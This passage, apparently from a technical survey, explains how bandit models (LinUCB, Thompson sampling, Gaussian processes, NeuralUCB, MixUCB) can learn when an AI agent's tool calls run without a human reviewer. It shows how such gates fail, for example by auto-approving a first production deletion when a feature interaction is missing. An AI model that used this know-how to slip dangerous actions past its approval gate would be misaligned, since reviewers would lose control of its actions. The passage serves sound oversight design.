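But standard Thompson sampling has the same problem as optimism. For the first production migration, with an estimate of 0.96 and v = 0.3, the draws have a standard deviation of 0.31, and 58% of them are above 0.9. A gate that acted on a single draw would therefore run the migration more often than not, even though nobody had yet approved or rejected an action in production.

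A safer gate uses the whole posterior and allows an action only if a large enough share of the draws is above 0.9. After 24 routine approvals, the share for a routine action is 84%, so a cutoff of 84% would give the same result as the lower bound in the table. A designer may find this cutoff easier to choose than β because it is a probability.

The posterior of a logistic model has no simple formula, so it is usually replaced by the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centered on the fitted weights with covariance H⁻¹. For the 24 routine approvals with λ = 1, only about 55% of draws from this Gaussian give an approval probability above 0.9, so a gate that requires 84% of draws to do so would keep asking for approval.

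### Choosing the features

The gate can only learn distinctions that its features describe. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, includes the labels `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests using them to decide which gate a tool gets. They would also make natural features, although they are only the tool author's claims and describe the tool rather than the particular call.

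Another approach, in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), classifies actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. According to the paper, having too few categories blocks safe actions, while having too many makes the scheme a burden to maintain. In a learning gate, extra categories also require more reviews, because the gate needs answers about each one.

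The reviewer's past decisions can also be features. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes earlier research that identified which factors influence people's decisions about access to their data, then used those factors and people's previous decisions to predict new ones.

A designer can also add the text of the call to the model's features. *ToolGate* (2026) decides whether a tool call by an image-reading agent should run, using logistic regression on structural features and a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It resembles an approval gate, but it is meant to save money. Its labels come from comparing the agent's best answer just before and just after each call, not from a reviewer, and it doesn't explore.

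The most dangerous omission is an interaction, where a combination of two features matters in a way that neither feature does alone. Suppose the shop's reviewer lets the agent read from production and delete data in the test workspace, but would never let it delete data in production. In its first weeks, the gate collects 100 approvals each for ordinary test actions, production reads and test deletions. Then the agent proposes its first deletion in production.

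With a constant, a production feature and a deletion feature, the gate's estimate is 1.01 and the width is only 0.05. The lower bound is 0.96, so the gate runs the deletion without asking. The width is small because the gate has many answers for each feature separately, and it doesn't account for the reviewer never having seen the two together.

The remedy is to add a fourth feature that is 1 only for deletions in production. The gate has no past approvals or rejections of actions with this feature, so the width rises to 0.30, the lower bound falls to 0.71, and the gate requires approval.

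Without this feature, more answers would not have fixed the model. Even with a very large and equal number of answers about each of the four kinds of action, the best weighted sum gives 0.75 for both production reads and test deletions, and 0.25 for production deletions. The gate would keep asking about all three, although the reviewer's answer to each never changes.

Li and colleagues included such combinations in their hybrid model by multiplying six reader features by six article features, giving 36 products. The number grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no features have 190 pairs, and the gate would prompt for answers about each unfamiliar pair until it had some. A practical compromise is to manually add the few combinations that could do serious harm.

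### What an auditor can read from the weights

A linear model is easy to inspect. In the example with two rejections, an auditor can read from the weights that a production target lowers the estimated approval probability by 62 percentage points, and V shows that only two answers support this. In a logistic model, each weight changes the score rather than the probability, so its effect in percentage points depends on the other features.

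The auditor can also trace an estimate to individual answers. As Chu and colleagues explain, LinUCB expresses the new action as a weighted combination of earlier ones, then applies the same weights to their rewards to get its estimate. Each of the 24 routine approvals contributes 0.039 to the routine estimate of 0.935. If the reviewer had approved the two production migrations, each would have added 0.013, for a total of 0.961.

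The weights don't necessarily reflect the reviewer's reasons. Suppose both rejected migrations happened on a Friday, and the model has a Friday feature. The answers don't distinguish the effect of migrations from that of Fridays, so ridge regression splits the penalty equally and gives each feature a weight of −0.38. An auditor might conclude that the reviewer objects to actions on Fridays. The estimate for a production migration on a Monday would be 0.57, much higher than the 0.31 it would be without the Friday feature.

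### A test with people

In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (AAAI 2025), Bhatt, Chen and colleagues tested LinUCB with human participants on the related problem of learning what kind of help to show a person for each question. Their tool, Modiste, used either LinUCB or a nearest-neighbor method, which predicts a person's error rate from the most similar earlier questions.

The researchers recruited 80 people online. Thirty classified 100 animal pictures each, with either no help, a model's prediction, or the distribution of answers from several other people. The other 50 each answered 60 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and foreign policy, either alone or with a language model's answer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two learning methods, a fixed kind of help, or a policy based on a majority vote of ten earlier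 participants' policies. They then compared error rates over the last ten questions.

In the picture task, both learning methods had lower average error than the alternatives, but only the nearest-neighbor method's advantage was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The researchers had deliberately blurred or otherwise corrupted some kinds of picture so that the most useful kind of help depended on the animal, which favored a method that could adapt. Each group also had only five people. In the question task, both methods beat working alone (p < 0.01) but did no better than always showing the language model's answer, because most participants did better when they saw that answer.

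In simulations based on 20 other participants, LinUCB's error rate was 0.19 above the best possible for simulated people who needed different help with different pictures, compared with 0.15 for the majority-vote policy and 0.08 for nearest neighbors. Bhatt and colleagues attribute LinUCB's poorer results to its assumption that error rates are a weighted sum of the features.

The study suggests that a bandit can learn something useful about one person from 60 to 100 answers. But Modiste had an easier task than an approval gate. Its participants made every decision themselves, and the correct answer was known after each one, so Modiste received a label in every round, whatever help it had shown. It could also explore with little risk, since the wrong help could at worst lead to a wrong answer in a quiz.

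## When does a kernel or neural model do better than a linear one?

After 300 approvals of ordinary test actions, production reads and test deletions, the shop's linear gate would have automatically approved the agent's first production deletion. A designer can add a feature for a dangerous combination, but nobody foresees all of them. Kernel and neural models can represent combinations that no one listed, but they won't necessarily flag them for review. A badly chosen kernel or network can make the same mistake as the linear model.

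### Similarity in place of weights

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two actions, here from 0 for unrelated actions to 1 for identical ones. A kernel model has no weight for each feature. It compares a new action with every action the reviewer has answered. With λ = 1, the estimate and the width are

estimate = kᵀ(K + I)⁻¹y

width = β √(k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + I)⁻¹k).

Here y lists the past labels, K holds the similarity of each pair of answered actions, and k lists the new action's similarity to each answered action. If the similarity of two actions is the sum of the products of their features, these formulas give the same results as ridge regression. Other similarity functions make the model more flexible than ridge regression.

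Suppose the shop's designer sets two similarities to 0.3, one between reading and deleting and one between the test workspace and production, and multiplies them to compare actions. A production deletion then has a similarity of 0.3 to both a production read and a test deletion, but only 0.09 to an ordinary test action (counted here as a read). The table shows several models' predictions for the first production deletion after the same 300 approvals, with β = 0.3.

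| Model | Estimate | Width | Lower bound | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no combined feature | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.96 | Allow |
| Kernel, similarities of 0.3 multiplied | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.23 | Ask |
| Kernel, similarities of 0.3 averaged | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.93 | Allow |
| Kernel, similarities of 0.9 multiplied | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.91 | Allow |

Only one of the three kernels leads the system to ask a person before a production deletion. Averaging the similarities assumes, as the linear model does, that the tool and the target have separate effects. Multiplying them drops that assumption, but when the similarities are 0.9, approvals for production reads and test deletions still count almost fully toward production deletions.

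The shop can't rely on its data to choose between a similarity of 0.3 and one of 0.9. The usual method picks the similarities that make the observed answers most probable. Because the reviewer approved all 300 actions, it picks 0.9, which leads to the deletion. Someone has to limit how far approvals carry over from one kind of action to another.

With the better kernel, the gate sends production deletions to the reviewer, and the rejections have little effect on other actions such as production reads. After six rejections, the estimate for production deletions is 0.08 and its upper bound falls below 0.2, so the gate starts blocking them. The estimate for production reads only falls from 0.992 to 0.991. In the linear model, six rejections would lower the estimate for production deletions only to 0.86, and would lower the estimate for production reads from 1.00 to 0.95.

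### Ou's gate

Ou's gate, published in May 2026, applies this approach to approvals. It gives each action a hidden score f(x), which stands for how acceptable the reviewer finds the action in its context, and converts the score to an approval probability:

p = Φ(f(x)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and a model that uses it to link a score to a yes-or-no answer is called a probit model. Φ closely resembles the logistic curve. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 1.28 gives 0.9 and −0.84 gives 0.2.

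The gate doesn't assume that the score is a weighted sum. It starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions, in which the scores of any group of actions follow a joint bell curve and similar actions have similar scores. A product kernel defines the similarity:

k = k(tool) × k(context) × k(time).

The tool part compares the tool's name, its arguments and whether someone can undo the action. The context part compares the repository, the type of file and the kind of task. The time part shrinks exponentially with the time between two actions, so old answers count for less. The kernel multiplies the three parts, so an earlier approval carries over to a new action only if the two actions are similar in all three.

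Each answer changes the distribution over scores. The exact result has no simple formula, so the gate uses the Laplace approximation described earlier, this time for the scores instead of the weights. For a new action this gives a mean score μ and a variance σ², and the approval probability is approximately

p ≈ Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)).

Greater uncertainty moves this probability, p, closer to 0.5. With μ = 1.5, p is 0.92 if σ² is 0.1 but 0.86 if σ² is 1. The gate then compares p with its two thresholds. If these are 0.9 and 0.2, it would allow the action with p = 0.92 and ask about the one with p = 0.86.

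This rule is less cautious than the lower bound used for the linear gate. An action with μ = 3 and σ² = 4 gets a probability of 0.91, so the gate allows it. One standard deviation below the mean, the score is 1 and the probability is 0.84, so a gate that used the lower bound would ask. For a single action with known costs, the averaged probability is the correct number to compare with the thresholds, and the lower bound adds protection in case the model is wrong.

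Ou gives two examples of how a user's answers would carry over to similar actions. Approving a file write in a project's source folder also raises the estimate for writes in its test folder. Rejecting a database command that deletes a table makes the gate less likely to approve one that empties it. A tool with no history gets the starting score, which in Ou's account leads the gate to ask the user. But that depends on the starting score the designer chooses. Users approve as many as 97% of prompts, and if the designer set the starting score to match that rate, the gate would run every new tool without review.

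### What the simulation found

Ou tested the gate on a simulated reviewer because no public dataset records one person's approvals over time. The simulated agent had 18 tools, each described by traits such as how reversible and how far-reaching its effects were. With eight levels of target sensitivity and seven kinds of task, this gave 1,008 combinations. The reviewer's trust grew during the project, then dropped abruptly at decision 750. While trust was low, the reviewer also vetoed irreversible actions on sensitive targets. This veto depends on a three-way interaction between trust, reversibility and sensitivity, which a plain weighted sum can't represent. The gate's inputs included the traits but not the veto or the level of trust.

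Ou ran the experiment with six random seeds and 1,500 decisions per run. In each run, the first 560 decisions were for learning, and the next 490 were used both to set the thresholds and to produce the main results. The comparison model learned about each tool separately.

| Result over 490 decisions | Gaussian-process gate | Separate model for each tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decided without asking | 68% | 100% |
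| Accuracy of those decisions | 97.3% | 68.8% |
| False-allow rate | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Accuracy on a combination never sent for review | 98.7% | 66.7% |

The models differ greatly in accuracy but have almost the same false-allow rate, so most of the comparison model's mistakes must have been wrongful blocks. In this simulation, sharing evidence between tools made the gate much more useful by reducing wrongful blocks, but it barely improved safety.

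Tuning thresholds on the same decisions that produce the main results usually makes those results look better than they should. Here the results were still good on the last 450 decisions, when the thresholds stayed fixed. The gate decided 64% of those automatically, with 99.7% accuracy and a false-allow rate of 0.3%.

The combination that never went to the reviewer was a file write to a test directory. The comparison model's 66.7% has a standard deviation of 47.1 points over the six runs, which is what four completely correct runs and two completely wrong ones would give. The result therefore comes from only six runs on one kind of harmless action, which the gate should allow, and it doesn't show what the gate would do with an unfamiliar dangerous action.

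Over the last 940 decisions, the gate asked 508 questions, 46% fewer than a gate that always asks. This doesn't fit well with the other results, where the gate asked about 32% of 490 decisions and 36% of 450, or about 315 questions in total. Ou doesn't explain the difference, and 508 is the safer figure for planning a reviewer's workload.

The gate's probabilities were also less reliable than its decisions. They differed from the simulated reviewer's true probabilities by an average of 19 percentage points, mostly because the gate was underconfident about actions unlike those it had asked about. Underconfidence leads to needless questions more often than to false allows. But because of it, a threshold of 0.9 in this gate doesn't correspond to a 90% chance of approval, so a designer can't calculate the threshold from the relative harm of false allows and needless questions and has to tune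 it on labeled decisions.

The simulation doesn't show whether a kernel does better than a linear model, because Ou didn't test a linear model with the tools' traits as features. Such a model would also share evidence between tools, as the shop's gate did with its production feature. The simulated reviewer also followed the same probit formula as the gate, an advantage the gate wouldn't have with a person.

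### NeuralUCB

A kernel needs a designer to say which actions are similar. A neural network can learn this from the answers. It passes the features through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, put such a network in the place of LinUCB's weighted sum and kept the rest of the method nearly intact. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, works like this:

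1. The network calculates an estimate f(x; θ) from the action's features x and its current weights θ.
2. The algorithm calculates the gradient g, a list with one number for each weight in the network. Each number is the rate at which the estimate for this action would change if that weight changed slightly.
3. The width is γ√(gᵀZ⁻¹g/m), where m is the number of units in a layer and γ sets the caution, as β did before.
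4. The algorithm picks the choice with the highest upper bound and observes the reward.
5. It adds ggᵀ/m to the matrix Z, which starts as λI, and retrains the network on all the rewards so far. A penalty keeps the weights near their random starting values.

The gradient g replaces the feature list x used in LinUCB. In a linear model, changing a weight changes the estimate in proportion to its feature, so g equals x and the two widths are equal. In a network, the gradient also includes the effects of weights in the hidden layers, so it can differ between actions in ways that the original features do not. An approval gate would replace step 4 with the cautious rule from the linear model.

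A very small network shows how this can catch the production deletion. Suppose its estimate is the usual weighted sum plus v × h, where the hidden unit h outputs max(0, production + deletion − 1). This makes h equal to 1 for a production deletion and 0 for every other action. The weight v starts at zero, so the first estimate is no better than the linear model's. But the estimate's gradient with respect to v is h, which was 0 for all 300 approved actions. The width is therefore 0.30, the same as when the designer added a combined feature by hand, and the gate sends the deletion to the reviewer. If the reviewer keeps rejecting such deletions, training moves v toward −1 and leaves the other estimates mostly unchanged.

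In this example the hidden unit was already the right one. A real network starts with many randomly weighted units, and only some of them respond strongly to any given combination. The width of the bound for an unfamiliar action therefore depends on the network's design and partly on the random starting weights.

Zhou and colleagues tested NeuralUCB on three synthetic, strongly nonlinear reward functions, such as a cosine, with 20 features, four choices and 10,000 rounds. They also turned four classification datasets into bandit problems of 15,000 rounds, in which the learner gained a point for naming the right class. NeuralUCB had much lower regret than LinUCB, which failed to learn almost any of the tasks. It also did better than a kernel method, although they stopped giving the kernel method new data after 1,000 rounds to save computation. A version of NeuralUCB that kept the gradient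 features of the untrained network did worse than the full method, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning new features.

The matrix Z has a row and a column for each weight. The network for the largest dataset, images of handwritten digits, had about 784,000 weights, so the full Z would have had more than 600 billion entries. On the four classification datasets, Zhou and colleagues kept only the diagonal, one number per weight. This makes the method practical but discards all information about how errors in different weights are correlated, so the width in those tests only roughly approximates the one in their theory.

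### Neural Thompson Sampling

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, use the same gradients to sample instead of calculating an upper bound. Each choice gets a bell curve for its reward. The network's estimate is the center, and the standard deviation is

ν √(λgᵀU⁻¹g/m),

where U is the same kind of running total as Z and ν sets the spread. The algorithm draws one number from each choice's curve, takes the choice with the highest draw and retrains the network after seeing the reward. Drawing a single reward is much cheaper than drawing a value for every weight. *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits* (2021) presents the method as ordinary linear Thompson sampling with the network's gradient as the feature list.

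As with linear Thompson sampling, a gate should use the share of the curve above its threshold instead of a single draw. With an estimate of 0.97, the share above 0.9 is 92% if the standard deviation is 0.05 but 64% if it is 0.2.

Neural Thompson Sampling was among the best methods on all six classification datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, and significantly better than every alternative on two. When they delayed the rewards and released them in batches, NeuralUCB's performance fell more than Neural Thompson Sampling's, possibly because random draws keep the choices varied between batches. An approval gate might not get this benefit, since it shouldn't use the draws to decide which actions to run.

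Both methods are hard to justify for a small team. Their tests ran for roughly 8,000 to 15,000 rounds, and every round returned a reward. If the shop's reviewer answers 30 requests a day, collecting 10,000 answers takes about 11 months, and more than 90% of them will probably be approvals. The formula for the width of the bounds is also less trustworthy than it looks, because its proofs cover only networks far wider than those tested. Someone would have to use real approvals to check that the true probability usually falls inside the bounds.

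### A linear model on top of a network

A design called neural-linear needs less computation because it separates learning the features from measuring uncertainty. For each action, the last hidden layer of a network outputs a list of learned features, φ(x). A linear bandit then uses φ(x) in place of x, with the same totals, estimate and width as before. The linear part updates after each answer, while the network retrains only occasionally. Zhang and colleagues credit the design to Riquelme and colleagues (2018).

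A network with 20 inputs and one layer of 100 units has 2,100 weights, so a method that uses all the gradients needs a matrix of 4.4 million entries, while the neural-linear version needs a 100-by-100 matrix, or 10,000 entries. *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023) describes the larger matrix as part of Neural Thompson Sampling. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) combines learned features with LinUCB and reports good performance on real datasets with less computation than NeuralUCB.

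Retraining causes a problem that LinUCB doesn't have. It changes the features of each action, but the running totals were computed from the old features. A gate that has kept its past actions and labels can recalculate the totals, which is easy for a few thousand labels. *Deep Neural Linear Bandits* (2019) deals with the harder case of limited memory, where a bandit may forget what it learned from discarded examples. One way to keep that knowledge is to adjust the new matrix until stored examples have the same uncertainty as before, and *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits* gives an algorithm for this.

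A worse problem for approvals is that the width covers only the linear part and treats the learned features as correct. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) similarly contrasts neural-linear methods, which explore only on last-layer features, with Neural Thompson Sampling, which accounts for the uncertainty of the whole network. Suppose the shop trains a network on its 300 approvals. Every label is 1, so training doesn't push the network to distinguish reads from deletions. If the network gives a production deletion the same features as an ordinary test action, the gate treats them identically. In the simplest case, with a single learned feature that is 1 for every action, the estimate is 0.997 with a width of 0.02, and the gate runs the deletion. The shop can guard against this by giving the linear part a few original features alongside the learned ones, such as the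 target and the combinations it most worries about.

### Features from a language model

A gate can use a pretrained language model, unchanged, as the lower part of a neural-linear model instead of learning features from the reviewer's answers. The language model has already learned a great deal about commands and their effects from its training text.

*OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent's choice of tools. Just before the agent names its next tool, the system copies the language model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model would predict the next word. LinUCB uses this list as its context, keeps separate totals for each tool, and starts with scores based on the tool's name. The language model doesn't change. The reward is 1 if the chosen tool is in the benchmark's reference solution and not yet used up, and 0 otherwise.

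The experiments with OLIVIA used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, on four benchmarks. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of chosen tools that were right with the share of right tools that the agent chose. OLIVIA did better than the same agent without learning in all eight comparisons, though some gains were slight. With Qwen3-4B, it raised F1 from 0.520 to 0.585 on one benchmark and from 0.162 to 0.178 on another. It also beat CLIN, which keeps written notes on past tasks, in seven of the eight. Another baseline, listed only as a bandit, scored the same with both language models, so it apparently didn't use their hidden states. It did worse than the agent without learning every time, which suggests that the features matter more than the bandit method.

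In a separate test on artificial data, Yu and colleagues found that the learner picked the best option 98% of the time when it got feedback after each step, and 36% of the time when it got feedback only at the end of a task. A reviewer who judges individual actions gives step-by-step feedback.

Text embeddings are a simpler source of features. In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) asked when a linear bandit on embeddings is enough and when a language model should make the prediction itself. In their own method, they query the model several times about each option and use the average answer as the estimate and the spread as the uncertainty. They compared the methods on made-up film recommendations with six reward rules, and on sorting bank customers' messages and other questions by topic.

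The language model did better when the reward depended on the meaning of a text. On one such task its regret was 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB. On another its regret was 35.6, compared with 43.2 for LinUCB, but a language model had also set the rewards for that task, which probably helped. When the reward was a linear function of numbers, LinUCB had the lower regret, at 36.6 compared with 54.2 for the language model. On the topic tasks, linear bandits with embeddings often matched or beat the language models at a small fraction of the cost.

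A general-purpose kernel may learn more slowly than a linear model, even though it can represent interactions that the linear model can't. In the same experiments, a Gaussian process with such a kernel had higher regret than LinUCB on five of the six reward rules, including three that weren't linear, and on one of those it did slightly worse than choosing at random.

Berdica and colleagues base a two-step test on their results. A designer first considers whether the reward depends on judgment about a text or follows from numbers and similarity. If that isn't clear, the designer runs LinUCB with shorter and longer embeddings and compares its accuracy with a language model's. In their tests, embeddings of 2 to 16 numbers learned quickly but stopped improving early, while embeddings of up to 768 numbers ended up more accurate after more rounds. A team with a few hundred approval decisions should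 therefore start with short embeddings. The model also needs the target environment as a separate feature, because a migration command with the same text for test and production has the same embedding for both.

### Answers predicted by a language model

A language model could also supply some of the gate's missing labels. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026) have a language model predict after each round what the unchosen options would have earned. LinUCB adds each prediction to its totals like a real reward, but with a smaller weight. At a weight of 0.1, ten predictions count as much as one real reward.

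On a news recommendation task, using a language model's predictions lowered regret over 100 rounds from 32 to 26 when the prompt asked whether the reader would click on each article. A more abstract prompt, which asked what reward an option would have produced, raised regret to 35. On a task of deciding which mushrooms to eat, with a heavy penalty for poisonous ones, predictions raised regret from 265 to 295, and to 365 when the prompt included more information. These numbers all come from a single run with one model, GPT-4o-mini, so a difference of six clicks could be chance.

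Pershin and colleagues also lowered the weight of the model's predictions when recent ones had been inaccurate. On the news task, this removed the benefit, with a regret of 33. They think the adjustment reduced the model's influence too much. But their formula and reported errors give weights of about 0.13 to 0.18, higher than the constant 0.1 that worked well, so the cause remains unclear.

This method would be riskier for an approval gate than for a news site. The gate could ask a language model how the reviewer would have answered about each action it allowed or blocked, but these predicted answers would narrow the width just as real ones do. At a weight of 0.1, 240 predictions of certain approval have the same effect as the 24 real approvals in the earlier example, after which the gate stopped asking. The gate could then run a kind of action that no person had approved. A designer who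 uses predicted answers should let them change the estimate but not the width.

None of these three systems learned from approvals. Their rewards came from film ratings, topics, clicks, mushroom data and matches with a reference solution. Most of their language models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. A newer model may well provide better features and predictions, but no one has yet tested whether these would match a particular reviewer's standards.

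### Choosing a model

For a single reviewer with a few hundred answers, a linear model with combined features for the worst risks is a sensible first choice. A Gaussian process is a good alternative if the designer can say which actions are similar and sets the similarity low wherever a mistake would be serious. A Gaussian process still takes little compute at this scale, and Ou recommends the exact calculation for up to about 1,000 decisions. A neural model makes more sense for a company that can pool answers from many reviewers, though pooling also blends their different standards.

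| | Linear | Kernel | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needs | Dozens to hundreds of answers with a few features | Similar if the similarities are well chosen, more with a general-purpose kernel | Thousands of answers if trained from scratch, probably fewer with a language model's features |
| Interactions | Only those the designer adds | Yes if similarities multiply, no if they add | Yes, once the answers include examples |
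| Trustworthiness of uncertainty | Good if the features are right, far too narrow if an interaction is missing | Depends on the chosen similarities, and probabilities can still be poorly calibrated | Weakest, because the theory assumes much wider networks and neural-linear widths ignore errors in the learned features |
| Computation | Very small | Small up to about 1,000 answers, then grows quickly | Regular retraining and a very large matrix, or a small one with a linear top layer |
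| Auditability | An auditor can read the weights and trace the answers behind them | An auditor can list the most similar past answers, but there are no feature weights to read | Poor, because learned features rarely have a plain meaning |

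## Which actions should the gate send to the reviewer?

Linear, kernel and neural models all produce an estimate of the approval probability and a confidence width. The gate still needs a rule that uses these numbers to determine which actions to send to the reviewer.

The gate can explore by allowing an action or by asking the reviewer. Suppose the shop's agent starts writing to customers, and the reviewer would approve half of its emails. With L = 10, sending an email without review gives an average loss of 5, while asking gives a loss of 1 and also produces a label.

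Exploring by allowing can reveal things the reviewer doesn't know, such as whether a new cleanup script deletes the wrong files. A mistake does little harm in the test workspace, where the orders are made up, but in production the script could lose real orders. Outside the test workspace, the gate should therefore explore by asking, although this takes the reviewer's attention.

### Three actions and seven rules

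This example uses the linear model again, with λ = 1 and β = 0.3. The model has a constant feature, a production feature and a new feature for messages to customers. The reviewer has approved 100 routine test edits and two of four production changes, and has never seen a message to a customer. The agent now proposes one action of each kind.

| Action | Estimate | Width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
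|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edit in the test workspace | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Production change | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| First email to a customer | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1.29 |

The email has the same estimate as the routine edit because an unseen feature has zero weight. Only their widths differ. The next table gives the probability that each rule sends an action to the reviewer.

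| Rule | Routine edit | Production change | First email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a random 5% of actions | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Ask if the estimate is between 0.2 and 0.9 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ask if the entropy is above 0.47 bits | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ask if the bounds are at least 0.5 apart | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Ask if one Thompson draw is between 0.2 and 0.9 | Under 1% | 99% | 38% |
| Inverse-gap weighting with γ = 100 | 9% | 93% | 9% |
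| Ask unless the lower bound is at least 0.9 or the upper bound at most 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Sending actions to the reviewer at random can reveal errors that the model makes with high confidence, such as approving the production deletion in the earlier example. Audits use random selection for the same reason. But random selection is slow to find rare problems. If a kind of action comes up ten times, a gate that sends about 5% of actions at random has only a 40% chance of sending even one of them. Most of the actions it sends are also routine edits.

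When the gate sends the reviewer only actions whose estimates fall between the thresholds, it selects those for which review has the lowest expected loss right now. A designer can widen this range, for example up to 0.95, to include estimates so close to a threshold that a few rejections would change the gate's decision. The gate would still approve the email without review, because its estimate is 0.99 and doesn't reflect how little evidence supports it.

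Entropy measures how evenly a probability is spread over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no answer it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of the estimate p reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5 and is 0.47 bits at both 0.1 and 0.9. An entropy limit of 0.47 bits is therefore equivalent to checking whether p is between 0.1 and 0.9. It misses the email for the same reason, and its two thresholds are always symmetrical around 0.5, so it can't account for a false allow doing more harm than a wrongful block.

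The width rule has the opposite weakness. It sends the email to the reviewer but not the production change. The gate must then allow the change, with an expected loss of 4.0, or block it, with an expected loss of 3.0, when sending it to the reviewer would have a loss of 1. Lowering the required gap between the bounds to 0.25 would send only one more production change to the reviewer, because the bounds are now 0.27 apart and any answer would narrow them to 0.245. The gate would then stop sending these changes, even though the reviewer rejects a large share of them.

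Thompson sampling uses both numbers, but the result still depends on a single random draw. For the email, 61% of draws are above 0.9.

The rule with two bounds, introduced with the linear model, sends both the production change and the email to the reviewer. It still depends on the model having the right features, and it can send the reviewer many actions that are close to a threshold.

### Inverse-gap weighting

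Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, built their algorithm SquareCB on a sampling rule that Abe and Long had proposed in 1999. The rule needs a predicted loss for each choice but no width. It finds the choice with the lowest predicted loss and gives every other choice the probability

1/(K + γ × gap),

where K is the number of choices, the gap is how much worse the choice looks than the best one, and γ controls how quickly the probability falls as the gap grows. The best-looking choice gets the remaining probability, and the algorithm picks at random accordingly.

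For the routine edit, the predicted losses are 0.14 for allowing, 1 for asking and 4.93 for blocking. SquareCB assumes losses between 0 and 1, so the gate divides them by 10. The loss for asking is then 0.086 higher than the loss for allowing, and with γ = 100 the gate asks with probability 1/(3 + 8.6), or 8.6%. It blocks with probability 2.0% and allows with the remaining 89.4%.

For the production change, the rule sends it to the reviewer 93% of the time, blocks it 4% of the time and allows it 3% of the time. The rule therefore explores partly by running production changes that nobody has reviewed. The share it runs unreviewed is larger when the gate handles fewer actions, because Foster and Rakhlin's formula sets a γ that grows roughly with the square root of the number of actions. For a linear model with three features, the formula gives a γ of about 12 for 1,000 actions and 93 for 100,000.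 At γ = 12, the gate would run 15% of such production changes unreviewed.

A safer version chooses at random only between asking the reviewer and whichever option has the lowest estimated loss. The gate then always asks about the production change and asks about 9% of routine edits.

Inverse-gap weighting works with any model that predicts well, including a neural network whose width is unreliable. Foster and Rakhlin point out that, for some classes of model, the regret of upper-confidence methods and Thompson sampling can grow in proportion to the number of candidate models, while SquareCB's grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. They also consider SquareCB strictly better than exploring at random on a fixed fraction of rounds. But because it doesn't use a width, it gives the first email the same 9% chance of a review as the hundredth routine edit. SquareCB also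 requires the loss of each choice it makes, and the gate gets that loss only when it sends the action to the reviewer.

### MixUCB

Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MixUCB*, combined LinUCB with a human expert who can take over when the learner is unsure. The learner chooses among K actions, for example six angles at which a robot arm can pick up a piece of food, and tries to earn the highest reward. Each round has these steps:

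1. The learner finds the action with the highest upper bound on its reward.
2. It subtracts the action's lower bound from its upper bound to get the width *w*, which is twice the one-sided width in the tables above.
3. If *w* is at least Δ, a threshold that the designer sets, the expert chooses an action and carries it out.
4. If *w* is below Δ, the learner takes its own action and observes the reward.

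The expert can give three kinds of feedback. With Type I, the learner sees which action the expert took but not its reward, as when a doctor takes over a patient's treatment. With Type II, the learner also sees the reward. With Type III, the expert predicts the reward of every action, and these predictions are right on average.

For Types I and II, the expert can make mistakes. The expert chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(αf), where f is the action's expected reward and α measures how rational the expert is. An expert with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large α nearly always chooses the best action.

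The learner keeps two confidence sets because rewards and choices are different kinds of evidence. One set contains the models that stay close to a squared-error fit of the observed rewards. The other contains the models that stay close to a logistic fit of the expert's choices. The true model should be in both, so the learner calculates its bounds using only the models they share. For example, if the rewards put an action's value between 0.4 and 0.9 and the expert's choices put it between 0.6 and 1.0, the value must be between 0.6 and 0.9, so the width is at most 0.3, which is less than either set gives alone. Type III feedback consists of rewards, so one set is enough.

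### What the theorems promise

Su and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features of limited size and that both sets always contain the true model. Under these assumptions, the learner never acts on its own when its chosen action is more than Δ worse than the best one. The best action is worth at most the highest upper bound, and the chosen action is worth at least its lower bound, so the difference is at most *w*.

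They also limit the number of questions, Q:

Q ≤ 10βd/Δ².

Here β is the larger of the two numbers that set the sizes of the confidence sets, or 1 if both are below 1, and it grows roughly as d log T over T rounds. Halving Δ quadruples the limit, while extra rounds raise it only slowly. The limit is much too loose for planning a reviewer's workload. In Su and colleagues' synthetic test, with d = 6, Δ = 0.75 and about 300 rounds, taking β as d ln T gives a limit of 3,650 questions, but with Type I feedback the learner stopped asking after about 100 rounds.

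Their regret bound has two parts. Over the rounds that the learner handles alone, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Each question adds c(α), the average loss from the expert's mistakes, which satisfies

c(α) ≤ R(K − 1)/(e^(αR) + K − 1),

where R is the largest expected reward. With three actions and R = 1, this limit is 0.42 for α = 1 and 0.01 for α = 5.

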